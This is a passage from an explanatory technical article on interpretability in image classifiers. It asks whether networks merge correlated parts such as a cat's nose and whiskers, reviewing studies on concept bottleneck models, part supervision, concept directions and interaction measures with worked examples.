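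A segmentation model then outlines up to nine features, such as legs, ears and eyes, in the old and new pictures, and the researchers measure how each one changes in area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle. For each unit they take the median change over 100 images. If *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>k</sub>* are the changes in *k* labels, their score for how far a unit affects one label alone is

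sparsity = (√*k* − Σ|*x<sub>i</sub>*| / √(Σ*x<sub>i</sub>*²)) / (√*k* − 1)

With nine labels, the score is 1 if only one changes, about 0.63 if three change equally, and 0 if all nine do.

Among dogs, a few units scored very high, and some changed almost nothing except the legs, the eyes or the ears. To get an overview, the researchers mapped all 2,048 units, placing those with similar effects on area close together and colouring each by the label it changed most. The overlap between snout, ear and head mentioned earlier comes from this map.

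This overlap between groups of units means that units that mainly change the snout otherwise have similar effects to units that mainly change the ears or the head. Individual units don't necessarily change all three, although a separate cluster analysis did find groups of units with combined effects. The researchers suggest superposition as the reason. But because the map is based on area, there may be a simpler explanation. A unit that makes the head larger will usually make the snout and ears larger too, and such a unit would fit the human category "head" rather well.

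The overlap could also come from correlations the generator learned. If dogs with long snouts tend to have a certain kind of ear in its training photographs, the generator may redraw the ears whenever a change in the style code lengthens the snout. Bau and colleagues found that a different generator, trained on outdoor views of churches, adapts its output to the context. Activating the same 20 "door" units added a door where a window had been, but not on a tree or in the sky, and the door's style depended on its location.

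The regression has a related weakness because the researchers fitted it only to generated images. If two parts always vary together in those images, the fit can't determine which of them a unit represents. The segmentation model isn't fully independent of the generator either, since it uses the generator's internal activations to find the parts.

Still, some units change only the ears or the eyes, so the generator can redraw some parts of a face separately. But it may make the parts look more dependent on each other than they are in the classifier. We could check this by moving the style code in random directions. If the snout, ears and head changed together as often as they do when a single unit changes, we would learn little about the classifier from the overlap.

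*Linking in Style* also tests whether the classifier uses these features by feeding the redrawn picture back into it. In one example, changing a single unit strongly affected the predicted probability for four of five dog breeds and could change the predicted breed. The visible changes were in properties such as colour or snout length. But the classifier processes the whole redrawn picture, so anything else the generator altered may also have affected the prediction.

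### Training filters to respond in one place

Researchers have to train a network with a different grouping to find out whether that grouping works as well, because experiments on a finished network can't show this. If the new network performs equally well, the ordinary groupings were one workable choice among several. If it performs much better and nothing else about the training changed, the ordinary groupings were probably reducing accuracy.

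In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to stop individual filters from responding to several object parts, such as both the head and the leg of a cat. For each filter in the top convolutional layers, they added a loss that compares the filter's activation map with a set of templates. Each template has a single peak at a different position and falls off around it, except for one that is negative everywhere. The loss is low if the map resembles a single-peaked template on images of one category and the negative template on all other images. The network also suppresses activity far from the peak. The method needs no part labels, because it assigns each filter to the category that activates it most, and training determines which part the filter detects.

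This loss favours a filter that responds in one place, but that place need not match a single semantic part. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, a template stays positive up to a quarter of the map's width from its peak. In a photograph cropped to a cat, this area could easily contain both nose and whiskers, so a filter that responds to the two together would satisfy the loss. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that the part a filter represents has no explicit name. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later paper on the method, also defines the aim as responding to the same part consistently across images.

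Their measure of success wouldn't detect such a composite either. For each filter, they computed the share of images in which its active region overlapped a given part by more than 0.2, and kept the highest share for any part. In VGG16 networks trained on one animal category at a time, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770, and the score for cats rose from 0.458 to 0.653. But they had first merged a cat's eyes, ears and nose into its head. The filters became better detectors of large body regions, and we can't tell from these scores whether the filters also separated the parts of the face.

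The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When networks distinguished one animal from everything else, accuracy fell in every comparison. For VGG16 on the PASCAL animals, it fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, more than tripling the error rate. When networks distinguished several animals from each other, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG16 and from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S, a smaller network.

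The drops in accuracy suggest that ordinary filters, including those that mix head and leg, suit the single-animal task well. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training make later learning easier. But their loss function also pushes each filter to respond to only one category, which directly gives the network information about the labels when there are several categories. The extra convolutional layer they added to the modified networks may also have helped.

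### Discouraging units that favour one class

Leavitt and Morcos tested the preference for a single class separately. They define a unit's *class selectivity* as

selectivity = (*μ*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*<sub>rest</sub>) / (*μ*<sub>max</sub> + *μ*<sub>rest</sub>)

where *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>rest</sub> is its average on the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then subtracted *α* times the average selectivity from the loss, so that a positive *α* encourages selective units and a negative *α* discourages them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

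In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training produced an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and it fell below that level only when selectivity went below about 0.10. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest setting accuracy fell to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a different ResNet lost only about 2% accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

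Training networks to have less selective units might only have spread the selectivity over combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of activations. The selectivity of these combinations also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. So near the output, these networks still had features that separate the classes, but spread over several units.

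These results concern classes rather than parts. A perfect wheel detector has low class selectivity because cars, buses and bicycles all activate it, while a composite of nose and whiskers that responds only to cats has high class selectivity. The gain from lowering selectivity is therefore not evidence that composites help, and it may come from units that share simple parts across classes. The results do show that a network can do well without units that each represent one class, so when a unit doesn't represent a single class, that is not a sign that it is defective.

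Leavitt and Morcos's results also conflict with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found from making filters exclusive to one category. Leavitt and Morcos changed nearly all layers, but they report similar results from changing only the last three, so the number of layers changed doesn't seem to explain the difference. The extra layer, the suppression of scattered activity or the pretrained weights might explain it, but neither study separates their effects.

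The preferred amount of selectivity may also depend on which errors matter. According to Freiesleben, a follow-up study by Leavitt and Morcos found that discouraging selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images, while encouraging it could make them more robust to certain deliberate attacks.

### Teaching the network human parts

Such attacks use *adversarial examples*, images with small pixel changes that people hardly notice, chosen to make the network give a wrong label. Researchers have suspected that networks would resist these attacks better if they recognised objects from their parts, as people seem to.

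Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier in two stages. The first stage assigns every pixel to a part or to the background, and the second, a very small network, classifies the image from the resulting part map alone. In one version, the second stage receives five numbers for each part: a confidence, two coordinates for its centre, and its spread in height and width. This resembles a concept bottleneck model, which must predict named concepts before the label. They trained both stages together, with a loss that combines errors in the label and the part map. The whole model has 26.7 million weights, about as many as the ResNet-50 they compared it with (25.6 million).

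They trained all the models on attacked images, using two standard methods, PGD and TRADES. The table gives the five-number version's accuracy in percent. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

| Dataset and training method | Clean images, ResNet-50 | Clean images, part-based | Attacked images, ResNet-50 | Attacked images, part-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet, PGD | 74.7 | 86.5 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
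| Part-ImageNet, TRADES | 90.6 | 90.8 | 7.7 | 24.1 |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 79.5 | 94.2 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| Cityscapes, TRADES | 96.7 | 97.1 | 52.5 | 63.0 |
| PASCAL-Part, PGD | 47.1 | 52.2 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| PASCAL-Part, TRADES | 80.2 | 88.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 |

Making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy on clean images, so the researchers matched the models on either clean accuracy or accuracy under attack and compared them on the other. With PGD, they chose part-based models with similar accuracy under attack, and these were more accurate on clean images. With TRADES, they chose part-based models with similar or slightly higher clean accuracy, and these were more accurate under attack. The part-based model had the better combination of clean accuracy and robustness on all three datasets.

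The successful attacks often changed the class a part seemed to belong to, but left its shape and its separation from the background correct. For example, the model might label a dog's head as another animal's head, but it still found a head in the right place. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that these shapes are harder to manipulate than other cues.

However, the comparison with a ResNet-50 alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the division into parts, because the two models differ in several ways. The part-based model receives outlines during training, which separate the object from its background as well as one part from another, and its second stage can use only the part map. The tasks were also small, with two classes on Cityscapes (people and vehicles) and five on PASCAL-Part.

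*Feature Averaging* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why separate features might improve robustness. In the setting it analyses, gradient descent produces units that each encode several features, and an attack can exploit this by combining those features in one small change. The paper reports that training with finer labels improves robustness, both in theory and in experiments, and relates this to the results for part-based models.

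A unit that adds up several features is easier to attack than a unit that responds to only one when the image contains just one of those features. Suppose a unit adds up four independent features of equal weight, and an image contains only one of them, at strength 1. An attacker can cancel the unit's output by lowering each feature by 1/4. The size of this change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is 1/2. If the unit responded only to the feature in the image, the attacker would need a change of size 1.

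But if the image contains all four features at strength 1, the sum is 4, and cancelling it takes a change of size 2. So the vulnerable units are the ones that add up alternatives, such as features of different kinds of cat. A unit that adds up nose and whiskers doesn't have this weakness, because the two nearly always appear together.

In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested part supervision on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Annotators outlined the parts in 100 photographs per class, and a segmentation network trained on these outlines labelled the remaining photographs. The researchers attached small side branches to three levels of a ResNet-50, and during training these branches predicted the part map from the network's intermediate activations. The researchers removed the branches after training, so the resulting classifier has the same structure as the one it was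 compared with. This makes the comparison a fairer test of the part labels than one between two different designs.

The gains were much smaller. Both networks trained on attacked images, and part supervision raised accuracy on clean images from 67.1% to 67.8%. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 39.1% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255, and from 21.6% to 24.3% under an attack that limited the overall size of the change instead. When the researchers used only the hand-drawn outlines, without the automatic labels, the results were worse than with no part supervision (65.5% on clean images and 33.0% under the first attack). They suspect that the network overfitted to the few photographs with outlines.

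The small gain from human part labels suggests that most of the groupings ordinary training produces work about as well on ImageNet as human parts do, at least in a network that has already trained on attacked images. The network may instead have learned to predict the parts in its side branches while its main path kept much the same features.

Li and colleagues also measured how often the network makes mistakes on the same distorted images as people do, beyond what chance would produce. Training on attacked images raised this score from 0.195 to 0.252, and adding part supervision raised it to 0.261. The researchers take the combined increase as evidence that people recognise objects from their parts, but most of it comes from training on attacked images.

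The part labels limit what this experiment can show about a cat's face. The researchers took parts from Wikidata, a public database, or asked volunteers which parts they considered important. For most four-legged animals, the volunteers settled on head, body, foot and tail. A ram also got horns, a flatworm counted as one part, and a guitar's strings were merged into the fingerboard because the two overlap. A network can predict a "head" region perfectly without separating the nose from the whiskers, so this training gives it no particular reason to separate them.

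## When one part is read from another: eyes, nose and other correlated features

A network can learn to report a part correctly without detecting it. Suppose a set of 1,000 training photographs includes 500 cat faces. Both eyes and nose are visible in 490 of these, and only the eyes are visible in the other ten. The remaining 500 photographs show neither part. A network that reports "nose" whenever it detects eyes is wrong only on the ten photographs with a hidden nose, so training does little to replace this shortcut with a real nose detector. If the annotators marked "nose" for every cat because all cats have one, the shortcut would be right on all 1,000 photographs, while a real nose detector would be wrong on those ten.

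This shortcut differs from a composite feature because it needs only an ordinary eye detector, whose output the later layers use as evidence of a nose. Hiding one part at a time shows which of the two a network is using.

| What the "nose" score depends on | Both visible | Nose hidden | Eyes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nose alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The eyes alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both together, as an AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
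| Half on each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row remains ambiguous because one unit may add up the two parts, or two separate detectors may feed the same score. To find out which, a researcher has to check whether an earlier unit responds to the eyes alone.

### Concept scores that ignore their own part

Concept bottleneck models are convenient for this test because they compute the label from named scores, such as "black wing" or "curved beak". They are meant to let a person read the scores to understand a decision, and change a score to correct it.

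Most of this research uses CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one annotator recorded which of 312 attributes were present. Researchers usually train on a reduced list of 112 attributes and replace the individual labels with a majority vote for the species, so all photographs of a species have identical labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the two sets of labels agree in only about 82% of cases. Annotators' mistakes and differences between males and females explain some of the disagreement, but in other cases the part isn't visible. If the species has red legs, the network is trained to predict red legs even when a branch hides them. A network that recognises the species could therefore match every attribute label without detecting any of the attributes in the photograph.

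The first evidence that networks do something like this came from saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and none of the maps for "leg color" highlighted the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that models can predict an attribute such as beak length without seeing the part it describes. Hiding the part is a more direct test than a saliency map, which is only an estimate.

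In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out the region around one part of a bird and measured how much the scores changed for attributes of that part and for attributes of other parts. They ran the same test on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. They also made a dataset of simple shapes, with a triangle or a square at each position, in which the shape at one position gave no information about the others. The table shows the average change in a concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1. A concept embedding model is a variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number.

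| Model and images | Concept's own region hidden | Another concept's region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, independent shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Basic model, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Basic model, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Concept embedding model, independent shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |

A model that uses the right part of the image should have a high number in the first column and a low one in the second. The basic model shows this pattern on independent shapes but not on birds, where hiding the tail affects predictions of the tail's attributes hardly more than hiding some other part does. In one example, the predicted tail colour stays the same when the tail is hidden. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the colour from the body or head.

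The contrast between shapes and birds suggests that correlations between parts cause much of the problem. But they can't be the only cause, because the concept embedding model reacts almost as much to the wrong shape as to the right one. Raman and colleagues still recommend such models, partly because the models did better on another test. Saralajew and colleagues read the small changes on birds as a sign that the scores are insensitive to the part in question. That seems the better reading, because a score that never changes, though stable, gives no information about what is in the photograph.

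That other test searches for the change outside a concept's region that most alters the concept's score. On the independent shapes, seven-layer networks had perfect accuracy, yet such changes could shift a score by more than 0.9 on average. So even without correlations in the training data, a network doesn't learn to completely ignore the rest of the image. But the search can produce images unlike anything the network would normally receive, so the result shows that pixels outside the region can change the score, not that they usually do.

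Raman and colleagues also calculate how accurately a network could predict a concept it never looks at. Suppose *s* other concepts each occur in at least a share *β* of images, and whenever one of them occurs, the unseen concept has the expected value with probability at least 1 − *α*. They give the bound

error ≤ *α* + (1 − *β*)<sup>*s*</sup>

If three cues are each visible in 90% of photographs, and a nose is present in 98% of the photographs that show any given cue, the error bound is 0.02 + 0.1³, or about 2%. The second term is the chance that all three cues are missing, assuming they go missing independently. That assumption fails for parts of a face, because a cat that turns its head hides several at once, so the real error could be higher.

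### Making a concept read its own part

One remedy is to limit how much of the image each score can use. Saralajew and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 with a BagNet, a network that computes each feature from a small square patch. They then trained a separate classifier to recognise the species from the concept scores, and its accuracy fell from 72% with the ResNet-50 to 43% with the BagNet. A classifier given the annotators' labels for each photograph instead reached 37.5%. Much of the extra information in the ResNet-50's scores therefore came from features that cover large areas of the image.

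But small patches didn't ensure that the scores came from the right part. When Saralajew and colleagues trained with species-wide labels, the patch-based scores for attributes of the body, wings and tail came from the head, which served as a proxy. This is a particularly clear case of inference, because a tail score that comes from a head patch can't combine the head and the tail unless the bird is so small that both fit in one patch.

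The labels seem to matter at least as much as the design. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) compares models trained on chest X-rays. Models trained with the same labels for every image of a class produced very similar saliency maps for all concepts. When each image had its own labels, the models used distinct parts of the X-ray for different concepts, but for several concepts these parts were outside the regions annotators had marked as correct.

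Another approach fixes in advance which part each concept may use. The model in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) summarises the photograph in twelve lists of numbers, one for each part of the bird. A wing-colour score can use only the wing's list. To make that list come from the wing, training penalises the distance between the centre of the area the list draws on and a point that an annotator placed on the wing. With annotated points on only about 27 photographs, 0.5% of the training set, the model achieved roughly three-quarters of the pointing accuracy it reached with points on the whole set. Species accuracy stayed within one percentage point throughout, so being able to use other parts of the photograph hadn't been helping the model much.

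This separation, which Ramachandram calls a structural guarantee, applies to the lists but not to the pixels. The lists come from the patch features of DINOv3, a vision transformer that exchanges information between patches, so the features at the wing may already carry information about the head. Hiding the head and measuring the change in the wing-colour score would show how much that score depends on the head.

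Reading one part from another is sometimes reasonable. People do it too, and if the tail is out of the picture, the colour of the chest may be the best available evidence. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that correcting some of a model's concepts by hand improves its accuracy more when the concepts are strongly correlated.

The score has the wrong name, which can cause problems when a person corrects it. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the label predictor learns how to interpret each score from the model's own scores. If "curved beak" tracks signs of the species all over the bird, the predictor uses it as evidence about the species. A person who looks at the beak and corrects the score then changes the prediction in a way that has little to do with the beak. The researchers didn't test such corrections, so it's unclear how much harm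 this does in practice.

### Face attributes and biased training photographs

In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) trained an AlexNet on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. When they covered or replaced the mouth in two example faces, the network's score for "wearing lipstick" hardly changed. They also developed a method to find such cases across the whole dataset.

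For each photograph, they approximated an attribute's score as a weighted sum of activations in the first convolutional layer. They then compared the weights for each pair of attributes using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. They checked the results against the relationships they had written down beforehand, such as that black hair and smiling should be unrelated. If the network used the same patterns around the eyes or nose for both, the method would report a conflict.

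"Wearing lipstick" and "double chin" were among the four attributes with the largest conflicts, but the network's error rates on them were 8.1% and 4.5%, below the average of 11.1%. The test photographs presumably had the same correlations as the training photographs, so inferring lipstick from the rest of the face usually gave the right answer.

The network made more errors on photographs with unusual combinations of attributes. Zhang and colleagues tested the five combinations where their method predicted the worst failures. Accuracy averaged 73.8% on ordinary photographs with the same attributes and 40.2% on photographs with the unusual combinations. When they chose five combinations from the label counts alone, accuracy fell less, from 74.1% to 60.4%. The links the network had learned between attributes were therefore a better guide to its failures than the correlations in the data.

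To test the effect of the correlations directly, the researchers created biased training sets. They picked ten random pairs of attributes from CelebA and ten from a dataset of scenes, and for each pair they removed some or all of the images in which the two labels differed. With all of these images removed, the labels no longer distinguished the two attributes. They trained 70 networks. The conflicts usually shrank as they put images back, but not in proportion. A slight bias between heavy makeup and a pointy nose produced a large conflict, while the network handled a bias between "male" and "oval face" well. This may be because some attributes are easy to detect on their own, which makes a substitute less useful.

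Raman and colleagues similarly varied the training data by keeping only some combinations of concepts. They then compared images that share the true value of one concept but differ in other concepts, and recorded the largest difference in that concept's score. When they kept half of the combinations, this difference fell to 0.06 on independent shapes and 0.14 on birds and everyday scenes. Keeping more combinations also keeps more training images, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data.

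Zhang and colleagues are cautious about calling every link a mistake. A network may use rosy cheeks to detect lipstick, and since both can be signs of makeup, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the two should be related. Whether a link counts as a conflict therefore depends on which relationships the annotators recorded as correct. The drop in accuracy on unusual combinations depends less on their judgement, so it is better evidence that the links cause errors.

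### Concept directions that tilt towards each other

Many networks have no scores for named concepts, so researchers look for a concept as a direction in the activations of a layer. They collect images with and without the concept, record the activations, and find a direction that leads from the activations without the concept to those with it. This direction is called a *concept activation vector*. Adding a small multiple of it to an image's activations shows whether the concept affects the prediction.

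The examples alone define the concept, so it can be confused with anything else they have in common. Freiesleben describes a dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The direction for "basketball" might then represent "orange".

Correlated concepts cause the same problem to a lesser degree, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose one unit outputs 1 if a person wears a necktie, and another outputs 1 if the person has a moustache. Half of the people in the photographs wear neckties. Of these, 80% have moustaches, compared with 20% of the others. The average activations are:

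| Photographs | Necktie unit | Moustache unit |
|---|---|---|
| With necktie | 1 | 0.8 |
| Without necktie | 0 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 1 | 0.6 |

If we use the difference between the averages as the direction for "necktie", we get (1, 0.6), which points 0.6 towards "moustache" for every 1 towards "necktie". The direction for "moustache" is likewise (0.6, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88. This similarity comes entirely from the choice of photographs, since the network stores the two concepts in separate units.

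Training a linear classifier to separate the two groups would avoid the tilt in this example, because the necktie unit alone separates them perfectly. If that unit were noisy, the classifier would also give some weight to the moustache unit, since moustaches help predict neckties. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes how, when two directions are entangled in this way, a measurement of the network's sensitivity to one concept includes some of the effect of the other, without the researcher noticing.

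Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to separate such directions without retraining the network. They fit all the directions together and add a penalty:

loss = fit to the labels + *α* × ‖*CC*<sup>T</sup> − *I*‖²

Each row of *C* is one concept's direction, and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A larger *α* pushes the directions closer to right angles, but may also move them away from the concepts they represent.

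They tested this on CelebA and on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. In FunnyBirds, they created a correlation by giving 70% of the birds with a particular beak the same kind of tail. On both datasets, the directions ended up at or near right angles to each other and still separated images with a concept from images without it almost as well as before, although some concepts, such as "young", did worse and others, such as "pale skin", did better. Performance dropped sharply when *α* was very large.

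Good separation on correlated images is weak evidence that a direction is right, because a necktie direction that partly detects moustaches also separates those images well. Erogullari and colleagues ran more informative experiments with a model that encodes a face as a list of numbers and draws a face from such a list. Moving the numbers along the original "necktie" direction added a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. The corrected direction added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face.

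In another experiment, they created the correlations themselves, so they knew the correct answer. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network trained to recognise blond hair would learn to use it. They also added white boxes to half of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction from the network's activations significantly reduced accuracy on clean photographs, because it also damaged other concepts. When they removed the corrected direction instead, the network did well on clean photographs and on photographs that all had a timestamp.

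However, this procedure assumes that the network stores different concepts in directions at right angles to each other. That is correct in the necktie example, where turning the two directions apart by equal amounts gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the actual units. If a network stored two concepts in overlapping directions, the same procedure would give two perpendicular directions that match neither. Erogullari and colleagues show that less entangled directions are useful for changing one concept at a time, but this doesn't establish that the network already stored the concepts separately.

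### Measuring whether two parts work together

The methods described so far show whether a score depends on a part, but not how two parts combine. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), for example, measures how much a model's confidence in a class falls when a concept is hidden, and how much remains when only that concept is visible. This helps distinguish the effect of a turtle's shell from that of its usual surroundings, which matters because about 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches. But a part may contribute little alone and a lot when combined with another.

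Quanshi Zhang, who led the study of face attributes, and his colleagues measure this with a quantity from game theory called the Harsanyi dividend. For a set *S* of image regions, the interaction is

*I*(*S*) = Σ<sub>*T* ⊆ *S*</sub> (−1)<sup>|*S*| − |*T*|</sup> *v*(*T*)

Here *v*(*T*) is the score for a class when only the regions in *T* are visible, and |*T*| is the number of regions in *T*. For eyes and nose, the formula becomes *v*(both) − *v*(eyes) − *v*(nose) + *v*(nothing). If the "cat" score is 0 with nothing visible, 1 with only the eyes, 1 with only the nose and 5 with both, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. Together, the two parts raise the score by 3 more than the sum of their separate effects.

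| How the parts contribute | Nothing | Eyes | Nose | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More together than separately | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Separately | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only the eyes count | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A positive interaction suggests an AND, and a negative one suggests that the parts can replace each other. Neither shows whether a single unit or a later layer combines the parts. The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 give an interaction of 0.1, but their logarithms give 0.

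*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) and *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) both illustrate the idea with a "face" concept made of eyes, nose and mouth. If a mask covers any of the three, the interaction becomes zero. This follows from the formula for any function, because the terms with and without the hidden part cancel out. The interactions of all visible sets also always add up to the score, as with 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 in the example, so neither property is evidence about what networks learn.

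The group claims, based on experiments, that only a few interactions are large. Ten regions form 1,024 possible sets, and a network could in principle use them all. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) reports that most interactions were negligible in several types of network, trained on tables, text and images. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, which are much simpler than photographs of cats. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) aims to prove that well-trained networks usually have only a few large interactions. If this holds for photographs too, a short list of AND-like combinations would describe how the score for one image changes as regions disappear, though these combinations need not match parts that people would name.

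A common objection is that masked images are unnatural. A network that has never seen a cat with a grey rectangle over its nose may respond to the rectangle as well as to the missing nose. Suppose the eyes alone and the nose alone would each score 2 without this effect, but the mask lowers both scores to 1 and leaves the full and empty images at 5 and 0. The true interaction is 5 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 1, but the measured one is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, so two-thirds of the apparent AND comes from the mask.

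Raman and colleagues tested whether the type of mask matters by replacing black with the average colour values of the training images, and found similar results on birds. But both masks look unnatural, so the test rules out only an effect specific to black. This is less of a problem for their main finding, that the score for a hidden part barely changes. An unnatural mask can easily lower a score, but to leave it unchanged, the mask's effect would have to offset the effect of hiding the part almost exactly.

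Real photographs with unusual combinations of features avoid the problem, as in the tests on CelebA. Such photographs are scarce because the features usually appear together, which is also why the network learned the link. Researchers therefore often have to create the combinations themselves, by pasting in another mouth or generating birds with mismatched beaks and tails.

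## Why merging correlated features can be efficient

Photographs that show a cat's whiskers without its nose are rare, both in training data and among the images available to researchers, so a network that merges the two parts rarely loses much accuracy. If the network has few units, it may do better to represent both parts with one unit and use another for something else. How much accuracy it loses depends on how often one part appears without the other and whether that difference matters for the label.

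### What one unit loses

Suppose the nose and the whiskers are each visible in half of all photographs, and that in 95% of photographs either both are visible or neither is. Then 47.5% show both, 47.5% show neither, 2.5% show only the nose and 2.5% show only the whiskers.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so knowing whether the nose is visible gives 1 bit. Also knowing whether the whiskers are visible adds only 0.286 bits, because the answer is usually the same, for a total of 1.286 bits.

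A unit that adds the two parts outputs 0, 1 or 2. Only an output of 1 is ambiguous, because either part could be the visible one. This loses 1 bit in the 5% of photographs where only one part is visible, or 0.05 bits on average. A second unit for this pair would recover only 0.05 bits. If it instead detected an unrelated part that is visible in half of the photographs, it would add a full bit, twenty times as much.

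We can see the same result by plotting each photograph as a point, with the nose on one axis and the whiskers on the other. The variance is 0.475 along the diagonal on which both parts change together and 0.025 along the other diagonal, so the first accounts for 95% of the total. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for compressing data, would keep the first diagonal and drop the second.

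| Photographs in which the parts agree | Information in the pair | Lost by adding the parts | Variance along the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.286 bits | 0.05 bits | 95% |
| 80% | 1.722 bits | 0.2 bits | 80% |
| 60% | 1.971 bits | 0.4 bits | 60% |
| 50% (unrelated) | 2 bits | 0.5 bits | 50% |

The same unit can therefore be efficient on cat portraits and wasteful on the collared cats of the veterinary clinic.

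This calculation assumes that the unit weights the two parts equally. With weights of 1 and 2, the unit would output a different number (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each case and lose no information. But the nose is visible at outputs 1 and 3 and hidden at 0 and 2, so later layers would need extra units to determine whether it is visible. Scaled to the same range, the four outputs are also a third closer together than the three outputs of the equal sum, so noise can more easily change one into another.

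### What the label requires

A classifier's loss rewards information about the label, not about the parts. Suppose half of the photographs show a cat. In these, both parts are visible 95% of the time, and otherwise exactly one is. In the other photographs, something that looks like a nose appears 20% of the time and something that looks like whiskers appears 20% of the time, independently. The label itself is worth 1 bit, and the detectors provide this much of it:

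| What the network keeps | Information about the label "cat" |
|---|---|
| One part only | 0.53 bits |
| Whether both parts are present (AND) | 0.74 bits |
| The sum of the two parts | 0.77 bits |
| Both parts separately | 0.77 bits |

Exactly one part is present in 18.5% of these photographs, so the sum loses 0.185 bits of information about the pair. It loses none about the label, because a nose alone and whiskers alone are equally good evidence for a cat. A model that has to reconstruct the photograph must either draw the whiskers or leave them out, and each error adds to its loss. A classifier may therefore merge parts more readily than such a model. But an ordinary loss doesn't penalise surplus information, so a classifier with spare units may well keep the parts separate.

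Whether merging works can depend on the set of labels. If the network also has to recognise monkeys, which have noses but no conspicuous whiskers, an output of 1 could mean a monkey or a cat with its nose hidden, so merging the parts now causes errors.

### Which pieces of a face are most informative

Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali (2002), in *Visual features of intermediate complexity and their use in classification*, carried out a similar calculation on real photographs. They took 138 roughly frontal photographs of faces and 40 side views of cars, cut out more than 10,000 rectangular fragments of many sizes, and searched for each fragment in every image. They then calculated how much the presence or absence of a fragment *F* reduces the uncertainty about the class *C*:

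*I*(*C*, *F*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *F*)

Here *H*(*C*) is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and *H*(*C* | *F*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the fragment is present. After picking the most informative fragment, they looked for the one that added the most information to those already chosen. The best eight face fragments each carried between 0.09 and 0.20 bits.

The most informative fragments were usually of intermediate size, with a median of 11% of the object. Ullman and colleagues explain this as a balance between how specific a fragment is and how often it occurs. Invented numbers can illustrate this balance for a set of images in which half are faces.

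| Fragment | Share of faces that contain it | Share of other images that contain it | Information about "face" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | 0% | 0.03 bits |
| Medium | 50% | 5% | 0.21 bits |
| Small | 90% | 60% | 0.09 bits |

A large fragment of a face is conclusive evidence that an image contains a face, but it almost never appears. A small fragment appears in most faces, but also in most other images.

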